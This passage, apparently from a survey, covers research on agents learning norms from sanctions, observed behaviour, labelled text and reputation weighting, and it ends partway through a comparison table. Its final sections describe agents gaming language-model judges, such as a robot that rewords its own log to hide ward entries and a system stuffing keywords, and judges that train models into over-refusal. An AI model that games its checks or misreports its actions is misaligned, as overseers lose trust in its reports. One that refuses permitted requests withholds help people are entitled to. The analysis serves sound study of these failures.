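Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, designed an agent that looks for whatever happened just before a sanction. They simulated a park where agents walk around, eat and sometimes drop litter, and where a few agents punish littering by yelling or shaking their heads. The observing agent can recognise these reactions as sanctions from the start, but it doesn't know what provokes them. It proceeds in four steps:

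1. When one agent sanctions another, the observer retrieves the last three events before the sanction.
2. It counts how often each type of action appears in these records and keeps the actions that reach a threshold, such as 50%.
3. It joins the remaining actions into sequences of two and then three, and applies the same threshold.
4. It asks a nearby agent whether each remaining candidate is really forbidden.

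In the paper's worked example, the observer has seen ten sanctions. Eating, littering, and the sequence of eating then littering each appear before all ten, and walking appears before four. The observer therefore can't tell from these records whether the norm forbids eating, littering, or eating and then littering. This is because the method counts only what happens before sanctions. If it also counted how often agents ate without anyone reacting, the observer would have much less reason to suspect eating. The observer has to rely on the fourth step instead.

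Agents learned the norm quickly by asking others. In a society of 100 agents with four punishers, every agent had identified the norm by iteration 7 if they could ask any agent that already knew it, and by iteration 91 if they could ask only punishers. However, the agent being asked might lie, and the observer asking has no way to check.

Agents also delete a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for it. In one run, the punishers left one part of the simulated world at about iterations 440 and 463, and by iteration 560 no agent there held either of the norms they had enforced. Deleting a norm is sensible if it no longer applies once its enforcers leave. But sanctions also stop when everyone complies, and an agent that deletes the norm then may have to relearn it by breaking it. Obligations need a different algorithm because the sanction is for failing to do something, such as leave a tip.

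### Combining sanctions with compliance

An observer can learn from compliance as well as from sanctions. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), represent the world as a graph and each trip as a path through it. Their candidate norms include "never visit this node" and "after that node, go to this one next". For each candidate, the observer keeps the odds that it is a norm, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. Each trip multiplies these odds by

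P(what the observer saw | norm) / P(what the observer saw | no norm)

The observer calculates one such ratio for sanctions and another for the choice of route.

For sanctions, Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99% of violations and react to 99% of those they notice, and that at each step there is a 1% chance that someone punishes an agent for an unrelated reason. If a robot enters the ward, the probability that a nurse scolds it is about 0.98 if the ward is forbidden and 0.01 if there is no norm, so a scolding raises the observer's odds that the norm exists 98-fold. If nobody reacts, the odds fall to about a fiftieth of their previous value. A step that doesn't break the candidate norm leaves the odds unchanged, whether or not someone reacts, so this observer, unlike the agents in the park, doesn't lose its belief in a norm just because everyone has started to obey it.

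The model assumes that most agents choose at random among the routes that comply with the norm, and the rest choose at random among all routes. Suppose there are two routes, one around the ward and one through it, and 99% of robots deliberately comply with a norm against going through. A trip around the ward then has a probability of 0.995 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so observing one nearly doubles the odds that the norm exists. Observing a trip through the ward divides those odds by 100.

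When a nurse scolds a robot for entering the ward, the two ratios almost cancel, because 98 / 100 is close to 1. A violation in a hospital where nearly everyone complies is about as unlikely as a groundless scolding in a hospital without norms. If the observer instead expects 30% of robots to ignore the norm, the trip divides the odds that the norm exists by only 3.3, and a scolded trip raises them about 29-fold. In the experiments, sanctions also had a larger effect when violations were more common.

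Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with the event mining used in the park and with the plan recognition of Oren and Meneguzzi. They scored each observer by the plans its inferred norms allow. Precision is the share of those plans that comply with the true norms, and recall is the share of all compliant plans that the inferred norms allow.

| Method, after 20 observed trips | 1% violations: precision / recall | 30% violations | 100% violations |
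|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65% / 96% | 67% / 85% | 57% / 74% |
| Event mining | 45% / 5% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Plan recognition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred norms that ruled out almost every compliant plan. The Bayesian observer did far better, but in most conditions over a third of the plans it would have followed broke a real norm. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian observer, because the researchers wrote the true norms in the same formal language that it uses for its candidate norms.

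Neither system includes a reinforcement learner. Savarimuthu and colleagues leave open what an agent should do with a norm it has found, and Cranefield and colleagues' agent picks compliant plans from a fixed library. Their agents never have to decide whether following a norm is worth losing reward.

### A classifier trained on public sanctions

Working at DeepMind, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) connected sanctions to reinforcement learning in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents show disapproval by zapping one another with a beam. An agent that has another within range but doesn't zap it counts as approving. All agents receive a shared record of these events, including what each agent saw just before deciding whether to zap. The researchers compare the record to a database of every time one car honked at another, or could have honked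 and didn't.

Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier. From a single image of the scene, the classifier estimates the probability that an agent in that position would zap. The agent also receives an extra reward that depends on the classifier's verdict:

- It gains α if it zaps when the classifier puts the probability at 0.5 or more.
- It loses β if it zaps when the probability is lower.
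- It gains and loses nothing if it doesn't zap.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so zapping everyone in sight would raise this extra reward only if the classifier labelled more than two-thirds of the targets as disapproved of.

The extra reward affects whom an agent punishes, but does not directly penalise the agent for doing things its own classifier disapproves of. The agent learns to comply because other agents zap it when it doesn't. The first zap freezes it for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps subtracts 10 from its reward and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

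The researchers tested groups of these agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. The group does best if it concentrates on one colour, but the agents disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two types of pollution more than the other. In both games, each agent takes on the colour of its latest job and turns grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

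Groups with the classifier earned more in total than groups that used the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting what the agents lost by being punished. In the berry game, the dominant colour came to fill more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps rather than from less punishment.

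There was no norm for the agents to discover when training began. Agents first zapped each other partly at random and partly to drive off competitors for food. The classifiers learned whatever pattern these zaps had, and the extra reward strengthened it. This helped groups to coordinate, but some settled on blue berries, which none of their members preferred. All the agents learned at the same time, so the experiments don't test whether a newcomer could learn the norms of an established group.

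The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's total reward rose sharply and then declined. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents that had started to cooperate may still have been zapped by chance, which would have trained the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise free riding once it had become rare. The second would resemble the problem in the park, where successfully enforcing a norm removes the evidence for it. Freezing the classifiers solves this, but then they can't adapt if the norm changes.

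In another test, agents trained their classifiers only on the sanctions they had seen themselves. They still did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those with the public record.

The classifier can learn only norms whose violations are visible in a single image. It could learn to recognise a robot in the ward, but a robot that missed the noon deadline for a blood sample looks like any other. The classifier could learn to recognise that violation if the hospital changed the robot's colour, as the games do.

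### Why arbitrary rules can help

Agents have to learn to enforce norms, and they need opportunities to practise. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They specified the rule themselves, so the agents did not have to work out what it was.

In one study, agents looked for food in a place where one kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came only later. By then an agent had done many other things, so it had difficulty connecting the harm to the berry. The agents got better at avoiding the berry when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it, because the punishment came much sooner than the illness.

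Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. On its own, this rule can only waste effort, because agents give up good food and spend time punishing those who eat it. Yet overall returns rose further. The researchers attribute this to the extra practice agents get in enforcing and obeying norms in general, which makes the group better at enforcing the rule that protects them.

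The benefit comes from practice, so it would presumably be smaller for agents that already know how to enforce rules. The result also matters for identifying norms. If a hospital's robots honked at anyone who crossed the blue floor tiles, a newcomer that looked only for rules with an obvious purpose would miss this rule and still be honked at for breaking it.

### Learning shared rules without sanctions

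The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) learn norms without sanctions. They assume that most others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so when others pass up reward, they treat it as evidence of a norm. Constraint inference from expert trajectories uses the same kind of evidence, but here the learner combines observations of several agents with different roles.

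The researchers call their setting a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. The augmented version adds a list of possible norms, each agent's degree of belief in them, and a cost for breaking a norm that the agent believes in. The agent's reward becomes

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

For each possible norm ν, P(ν) is the agent's current belief that the norm is in force, and C(ν) is the penalty for breaking it. The last term, ν(h), is 1 if the agent's history h violates the norm and 0 otherwise. The product of the three is the familiar penalty, scaled by the agent's belief. If the delivery robot's penalty for breaking the ward norm is 3 for each of two cells, the ward route is worth 16 − 6P. The robot goes around once P exceeds two-thirds.

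The agents in the experiments use simpler rules. In some experiments they follow every norm to which they assign a probability of at least 95%. In others they draw a random set of norms according to their beliefs, follow it for 10 or 15 steps, and draw again. They plan to maximise reward minus the penalties for breaking prohibitions. When an obligation comes into force, they switch to a plan for fulfilling it, then return to collecting reward.

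The agents' world contains apple trees, a river that gets dirty, and marked territories. Each agent has a visible role. The researchers generated 68 candidate rules by combining facts and thresholds. One forbids taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. Each rule starts with a probability of 5%.

Suppose a new robot starts out 5% sure that there is a norm against entering a ward, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then sees a colleague go around the ward, which has a probability of 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each such sighting multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so three sightings multiply them by 9³ = 729, raising them to 729 / 19, or about 38 to 1. The robot is now 97% sure of the norm and starts to follow it.

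The result depends mainly on the figure of 0.1, which is based on the assumption that robots would nearly always cut through the ward if allowed. The next table keeps the probability under the norm at 0.9 and varies this assumption.

| Probability of going around without a norm | Three sightings multiply the odds by | Belief rises from 5% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 729 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 23% |
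| 0.9 | 1 | 5% (no change) |

Cranefield and colleagues assume that agents without norms find every route equally attractive, which corresponds to the second row when there are two routes. This assumption can be badly wrong. In a building where 90% of robots would go around even without a norm, a learner that assumed 50% would multiply the odds of a norm by 1.8 each time it saw a robot go around, and ten such trips would raise its belief in the norm from 5% to about 95%. Their formula can give more efficient routes more weight, but they did not use this option in their experiments.

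Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan calculate the probabilities by planning. Their learner computes Q-values for the other agents with and without each norm, and assumes that those agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q. This accounts for the reward that others give up, but it requires a reasonably accurate model of the world and of what the others want.

Multiplying 9 by itself also assumes that the three trips are independent evidence. If all three robots went around because of the same wet floor, the second and third trips add no evidence beyond the first.

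### What the learner gets wrong

Considering every combination of 68 rules would mean comparing 2⁶⁸ possible sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner instead updates each rule separately, as if it were the only norm. This makes the calculation manageable, but it counts the same behaviour as evidence for several rules. If the ward is the only part of the hospital with a green floor, the odds of "keep out of the ward" and "keep off green floors" would each be multiplied by 729. A joint calculation would take into account that either rule alone is enough to explain the trips.

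In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real. The researchers note that learning norms without a model of the world takes millions of steps. The comparison is uneven, though, because their learner starts with a list of candidate rules and can plan, while Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with images.

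Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. Others described situations that never came up. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and concluded that moving was then forbidden. The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay the cleaners. Payment was hard to complete because farmers had to run after the cleaners to hand over their apples, and the learner took failed payments as evidence against the norm. Its belief in the norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

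The researchers then gave agents limited lifespans and added a newcomer whenever one died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Most of these obligations applied to a single role, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from. Random sampling of norms made this worse, because an agent could draw a new set halfway through fulfilling an obligation and abandon it, leaving observers with less evidence that the obligation existed.

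In a final experiment, three learners started without experienced agents to copy. They tried possible norms at random, and each treated the others' behaviour as evidence of what the norms were. Their beliefs converged, but often on useless rules, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Köster and colleagues showed that the harmless-berry taboo, also useless in itself, raised returns, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report no such benefit from these rules. They suspect that the fixed cost of breaking a norm helps keep bad norms in place, because agents avoid violations whether or not the norm is useful.

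### When enforcement is uncertain

An agent with no built-in preference for following norms may respond only to the risk of being caught. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that learns that risk from experience. The agent drives across a 5-by-5 grid and can park once on the way. Parking legally earns 20. Parking illegally earns 50 if undetected and loses 100 if detected. The agent doesn't know the probability of detection, D.

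Illegal parking earns an average reward of 50(1 − D) − 100D = 50 − 150D, where D is the probability of detection. This equals the legal reward of 20 when D is 0.2. An agent trained with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, switched from illegal to legal parking when D was about 0.22. When enforcement was lax, a Q-learning agent valued the two parking places almost equally and wavered between them. The researchers could not explain this.

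The same calculation applies to the delivery robot, which earns 4 more by going through the ward than by going around. If the hospital checks each trip with probability d and subtracts a penalty p when it catches the robot in the ward, the robot does better by complying only if d × p is greater than 4. The hospital therefore has to catch more than 40% of violations if the penalty is 10, but just over 10% if the penalty is 40. Li and colleagues point out that an organisation can keep its level of monitoring secret and look for the least monitoring that still produces the compliance it wants.

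In the parking study's second experiment, the agent first trained without enforcement, and then all its violations were punished. The SARSA agent's total reward fell at first, but within a few episodes it was parking legally and earning about 80 per trip, compared with 110 before. It is easier for an agent to learn that enforcement has started than that it has stopped, because an agent that keeps breaking the norm soon encounters the new penalties. If the hospital stopped checking the ward, a robot that always went around it would find out only by entering the ward as an experiment. Agents in the parking study experimented by choosing a random action 10% of the time.

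The parking agent learns a single value for the illegal space, which depends on both the norm and the detection probability D. It doesn't learn either one separately. When D is 0.1, the value is 35, the same as for a legal space that always earns 35. When D is 0, the agent has no sign that a norm exists.

### Sanctions as evidence and as cost

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan observe that a sanction provides both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. The two can come apart, as these reactions to a robot in the ward show:

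| What happens | Evidence of a norm | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse shakes her head | Strong | 0 |
| The hospital fines the robot 10 on one trip in twenty | Strong when it happens | 0.5 |
| The hospital charges every robot 5 for wear on the floor | None | 5 |
| Another robot blocks its path to reach a charger first | None | 1 for each step it waits |

An agent that responds only to its own losses would keep using the ward in the first two cases, where there is a norm, and avoid it in the third, where there is only a fee. One that responds only to evidence would identify the norm in the first two cases but need another reason to obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan address this by giving agents an internal penalty for violations, which applies whether or not anyone is watching.

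When one of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents zaps another, the zap reduces the target's reward and becomes training data for every classifier in the group. But the data don't distinguish a zap meant as punishment from one meant to win a berry, so the fourth case in the table would also count as evidence. Cranefield and colleagues allow for such cases by assuming a 1% chance of an unrelated punishment. That figure is reasonable for a hospital but probably too low for a group of agents competing for food.

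The level of monitoring affects both its cost and the evidence available to an observer. Suppose an observer sees ten trips through the ward, and one of them leads to a scolding. If it assumes, as Cranefield and colleagues do, that about 98% of violations draw a reaction, the nine trips without one reduce the odds of a norm to practically nothing. If it assumes that only 10% of violations draw a reaction, the scolding multiplies the odds by 10.9 and each of the other trips multiplies them by 0.9, so they rise about fourfold. Both calculations leave out the evidence from the choice of route. The first assumption would be right in NormGym, where every violation draws a flag, but wrong in most hospitals.

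The observer can measure the level of monitoring by counting unpunished violations only if it already knows the norm. If it doesn't, it can estimate both together by keeping separate odds for "the ward is forbidden and staff react to most violations" and "the ward is forbidden and staff react to few".

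## Learning what counts as a violation from text and labelled data

A new agent that learns norms from sanctions has to be present when someone breaks one. Stories, driving records and past decisions contain similar evidence, and a program can learn from them before the agent starts work. The result is often a classifier that labels a described action as a violation or not, without stating any norm.

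### A classifier trained on a comic strip

*Goofus & Gallant* is an educational comic strip about two children: Goofus, who always misbehaves, and Gallant, who behaves like a model child in the Western society of the time. Every sentence about them therefore comes with a label. In 2019 Frazier and colleagues used the strip to train a classifier built on two language models, BERT and XLNet. For a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing", it returns one score for normative behaviour, L₊, and one for non-normative behaviour, L₋. The classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the strip, and 83% and 85% on two collections of text it had not trained on.

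Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, gave this classifier to reinforcement learning agents. They call it a normative prior because the agent has its judgements before it starts the task. They tried three ways of combining it with the task reward R:

| Method | What the classifier changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
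| GG-pos | The reward | R × L₊ |
| GG-mix | The reward | R × (L₊ − L₋) |
| GG-shaped | The agent's preference score P for each action | P × (L₊ − L₋) |

GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and re-ranks the available actions before each choice, so it works like a softer version of the action filter.

Multiplying by the classifier's score can reward violations and fail to reward kind actions. The delivery robot loses 1 for each step, so if the classifier gives entering the ward a score of L₊ − L₋ = −2, GG-mix turns the reward of −1 into +2, and the robot gains by going in. GG-shaped has the same fault when P is negative. Under GG-pos or GG-mix, an action that earns no task reward earns nothing, even if it is kind.

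The researchers tested the methods in three text games, in which the agent picks commands from a list. Fifty crowdworkers wrote longer descriptions of the actions, and the classifier judged one of three descriptions, chosen at random each time. In Playground World, a player gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates. In Superhero World, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. In Clerk World, a post office worker stamps forms and loses the reward for one form each time they help someone.

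| Game | Task reward only | GG-pos and GG-mix | GG-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Skipped the optional normative actions | GG-pos took normative actions about 40% of the time | About 40% |
| Superhero | Favoured the violent shortcut | Almost always took the peaceful route | Took the peaceful route more often than not |
| Clerk | Did not learn to help | Hardly ever helped | Helped far more, but earned only about 40% of the best task reward |

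In the first two games, every agent still reached the maximum task reward. Al Nahian and colleagues think GG-pos and GG-mix failed in Clerk World because the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. The formulas suggest, more simply, that they failed because helping earns nothing in the task, so there is no task reward to multiply.

### Where the classifier goes wrong

The classifier's average scores for some of the actions are surprising:

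| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated annoying teammates as normative and walking south as non-normative, and it rated shooting the robbers slightly higher than talking them into surrendering. It made these mistakes partly because the comic strip has only two kinds of behaviour, so the classifier has no category for an act that is neither good nor bad.

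The wording of the descriptions also affected how the GG-mix agent played Superhero World. It strongly preferred the peaceful route with two of the three sets of descriptions, but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third, although the game was the same.

The 40% figure for Playground World is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted an action as normative if it was not on the shortest route to the goal and did not lose the game. Read literally, this definition includes actions that annoy teammates.

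Even an accurate version of this classifier would not capture the hospital's norms. "He took the parcel through the ward to save time" sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't heard of the prohibition. A classifier trained on the hospital's incident reports might do better. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that any such classifier could replace theirs, though they concede that suitable collections of text are uncommon.

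### Weighting rewards by reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) treats written and learned norms differently. The written norms cover safety and law. If the agent chooses an action that breaks one, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The learned norms come from recorded behaviour, and the agent can break them, but it loses reputation when it does.

Reputation, w, is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the system measures how far the chosen action is from the nearest one that each set of norms allows. An action at distance d has an alignment of (τ − d)/τ, or 0 if d is larger than τ, so τ sets how large a deviation the designer tolerates. The smaller of the two alignments is δ, and the new reputation is

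w′ = min( w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ )

A violation therefore lowers the agent's reputation to δ at once, while compliance restores it slowly at first and then faster. Here α is the speed of forgiveness, not the learning rate. With α = 10, an agent that has lost its whole reputation recovers it in four compliant steps, rising to 0.001, 0.012, 0.134 and then 1. With α = 0.1, recovery takes 45 steps.

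The agent then receives R × w′ if the task reward R is positive, and R × (2 − w′) if it is negative. An agent with no reputation gains nothing from positive rewards and loses twice as much from negative ones. The separate rule for negative rewards avoids the sign error in GG-mix. It also partly addresses Alcaraz's objection to multiplying rewards by zero, since an agent can no longer escape a loss by breaking a norm.

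The first experiment is a calculation for a 49-cell grid. Reaching the goal earns 100, every other step loses 1, and a learned norm says to keep off the lawn. Varys and colleagues compared three fixed routes:

| α (steps to recover) | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Keeps off the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (4) | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 (5) | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 (8) | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 (9) | −8 | 27 | 67 |

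The compliant route is worth 67 whatever α is, so a designer can keep lowering α until that route is the best one.

In the second experiment, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction and received more reward for driving faster. The written norms were a limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's safety rules. For the learned norms, the researchers trained a model on simulated human drivers to predict the lowest and highest acceptable speed, and set τ to 1 km/h.

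| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Stopped for crossing traffic |
| Both kinds of norm, α = 0.1 | About 225 | Much like the humans |
| Both kinds of norm, α = 0.5 or 10 | About 200 | Faster than the humans |
| Written norms only | About 150 | Accelerated sharply to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Crossed without stopping |

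A statistical test found no significant difference between the humans and the car with both kinds of norm (p = 0.42), but that does not prove they drive alike. The "humans" followed the same driving model that enforced the safety rules. The researchers switched those rules off for the car with only learned norms, so its dangerous crossing mainly shows the value of a component that blocks unsafe actions.

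Learned norms can also include bad habits. Some of the simulated humans broke the speed limit, and the car with only learned norms copied them. Adding the written limit stops the speeding. But if every driver in the data sped, a car that kept to the limit would lose reputation for it, because δ is the smaller of the two alignments.

### Weighting compared with subtracting

Weighting adjusts to the size of the task reward. Suppose the hospital multiplies all the delivery robot's rewards by ten. The ward route is then worth 160 and the way around 120, so a penalty of 3 per ward cell no longer changes the robot's choice. With weighting, every total grows tenfold and the choice stays the same.

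But the loss from a violation now depends on when the next reward arrives. Suppose the ward norm is learned, each ward cell reduces the robot's reputation to 0, and α is 10. The robot crosses the ward in its second and third steps and delivers the parcel in its fourth, when its reputation is only 0.001. The value of the ward route falls from 16 to about −5. If the laboratory were three steps farther away on both routes, the robot would regain its full reputation by the time it arrived. The value of the ward route would then fall only from 13 to about 8.1, while the way around would be worth 9. If the way around took one more step, the robot would cross the ward.

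Weighting also has no effect where there is no reward. A robot that is idle at night and loses no reward for moving could wander through the ward until shortly before its first delivery. A subtracted penalty would apply on each visit to the ward. However, the penalty has to be the right size and α has to be the right speed, and in both experiments the researchers tried several values before finding one that worked.

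### Learning exceptions from labelled cases

Classifiers output verdicts without reasons. Alcaraz also wanted reasons, because the judge in π-NoCCHIO needs a graph of arguments for each stakeholder, and ordinary users have neither the time nor the expertise to draw one. His algorithm, ARIA, builds the graph from past cases, each with a list of facts and a yes-or-no label. The possible arguments are facts such as "emergency drugs = yes", plus a special argument, called the target, that represents the answer yes.

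Suppose a hospital has records of 100 trips, with a label for whether the ward prohibition applied. It applied on 80 ordinary trips, lapsed on 15 with emergency drugs, and applied again on 5 with emergency drugs during a quarantine. The search could go like this:

1. The graph starts with only the target, "the prohibition applies". It is wrong about 15 trips.
2. ARIA adds an attack from "emergency drugs" on the target. The graph is now wrong about 5 trips.
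3. It adds an attack from "quarantine" on "emergency drugs". The graph now fits every trip.

At each stage, the algorithm considers graphs that differ from the current one by one attack and prefers the one with the fewest errors, breaking ties in favour of fewer attacks. For a new case, it removes the arguments whose facts are absent and computes the grounded extension, as the judge does. One variant, n-ARIA, adds arguments for missing facts, and another lets arguments support as well as attack each other.

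Alcaraz compared the three with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on six public datasets. The figures are average accuracies over ten runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | n-ARIA | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
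| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA averages 91.5% across the six datasets and the baseline averages 89.5%, but ARIA leads only because of its result on the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, it is about two points behind. That is a modest loss in return for a graph people can read, but none of the datasets is about norms.

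A seventh dataset comes closer. It has 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA and the variant with support both reached 98.4% accuracy but produced different graphs. In ARIA's graph, the number of children could override the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, while in the variant's graph nothing could. Because both graphs fit the data equally well, the data cannot show which is right. The hospital would have the same problem if its five quarantine trips had been the only ones at night, because "night" would explain the labels as well as "quarantine" does.

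ARIA finds exceptions to a norm that the designer already has. Alcaraz reviewed 35 norm mining methods from about 15 years of research to help designers find the norms in the first place. His main conclusion is that the choice of method depends on the data available and on how many personal norms the observed agents have. Data mining suits structured records, and language processing suits free text. Some methods can't separate one person's habits from the norms of the group, so they are unsuitable for observing people. How a learner could make that distinction when it can watch only one agent remains an open problem.

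Avery and colleagues built Norms Miner, one of the methods for text, to extract norms from bug reports in open-source software projects. It had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.73, so it missed about a quarter of the norms, and about a quarter of what it returned was wrong. None of the reviewed methods used audio or video.

### Language models as judges during training

Language models can now judge whether an agent has violated a written norm from a record of what it did. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used GPT-5 mini to check whether agents in three simulated environments followed norms adapted from real policies, such as advertising standards. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, and its errors were more often missed violations than false alarms. The study used the judgements to measure behaviour and did not train agents on them.

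The best-tested case of a model judging an agent's actions during training comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for harmful actions such as killing, stealing and deception. Pan and colleagues, who created it in 2023, gave a Q-learning agent an "artificial conscience", a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa. When the classifier's harm score for an action passes a threshold, training subtracts a penalty from that action's Q-value. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this agent with their own method, which leaves training unchanged and mixes a classifier's action probabilities, in a proportion α, with those of the trained agent as it plays. Their classifiers were 88.8% accurate on average.

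| Agent | Game points | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Classifier mixed in during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

These are averages over ten games, and the violations come from the benchmark's labels, so an agent could not improve its result just by fooling the classifier. The conscience removed about 35% of violations but lost 7% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better, and it does allow finer control. With α = 1, an agent steered away from killing killed half as often as a random agent, while the agent with a conscience killed slightly more often than the random one. But the fully steered agents scored no better than random play. The conscience, applied during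 training, gave the better compromise for an agent that still has a job to do. Comparing totals is a little unfair to the steered agents, because each was steered away from only one kind of harm.

Other designs give the language model a smaller role. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses a frozen model only to extract facts from camera images. The system then checks those facts against written traffic rules to determine whether the car has complied, and includes the result in the reward. This supplies the labels that hand-specified detectors need.

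Such a model can be more useful in some tasks than in others. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to warn an agent of danger. In one driving task, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In a racing task, none of the scores rose before a collision, so the warnings had almost no effect.

### What an agent gains from a judge's mistakes

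Suppose a language model checks the delivery robot's trip log for ward cells but misses one in ten. The robot receives a penalty of 3 for each one reported. If the misses are random, they have the same effect as gaps in monitoring, and a larger penalty can make up for them.

Suppose the judge misses a violation whenever the log entry uses "the east wing" for the ward. Before training, this happens on one trip in ten, so the judge catches 90% of violations. If the robot writes its own log, it can learn to use that phrase every time, and the judge then catches none. The ward route is worth the full 16, and the robot gains 4 per trip, as if there were no norm. The hospital's records show perfect compliance, although the robot enters the ward on every trip. No penalty can change this, because the judge never reports a violation.

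*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. The noise averages out, but an agent can learn to exploit the bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a real example from a system that improved its own prompts. The system learned that its judge favoured certain keywords and began every explanation with boilerplate full of them. Checking a judge on a few examples may not reveal how unreliable it is. The same study tuned a judge to 80% agreement with human labels on 15 software projects, but agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54.

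*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a pattern only if the agent produces it and the judge rewards it, so an agent can't learn to exploit a flaw it never comes across. Of 174,760 answers from one untrained model, only 19 fell into any of 14 known families of tricks. A robot that never writes "the east wing" will not discover what effect the phrase has. An audit should therefore examine the agent's habits as well as the judge's errors.

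A judge can also be consistently too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge wrongly rejects correct answers in a regular pattern, the trained model learns the pattern and refuses to answer. Using several judges does not help if they all wrongly reject the same answers. If the robot's judge never accepted the exception for emergency drugs, the robot would learn to take the long way with every urgent delivery.

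Doing nothing is often the easiest way to satisfy a judge that only checks for violations. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a language model trained only on a safety judge's verdicts became almost perfectly safe by refusing a very large share of requests. When the developers also penalised excessive refusals, the model's safety score still rose from about 60 to over 97, as measured by a judge not used in training.

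*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) avoids the judge's blind spots by replacing the judge with a fixed set of rules. It scores an agent by its success at the task minus a penalty for each action the rules would have blocked. The agent can't reduce the penalty with clever wording, but someone has to write the rules first.

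## What the architectures assume, and what happens when the norm is hidden

Before any of these agents can follow a norm, somebody has to supply the norms themselves, a labelling function, recordings of well-behaved agents, or a community that reacts to violations. The table compares the main architectures by what each one requires. A violation signal goes to the agent that broke the norm, usually as a penalty. Public sanctions are reactions that bystanders can also observe.

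| Architecture | Norms | Labels | Violation signal | Public sanctions | Compliant demonstrators | What it learns |
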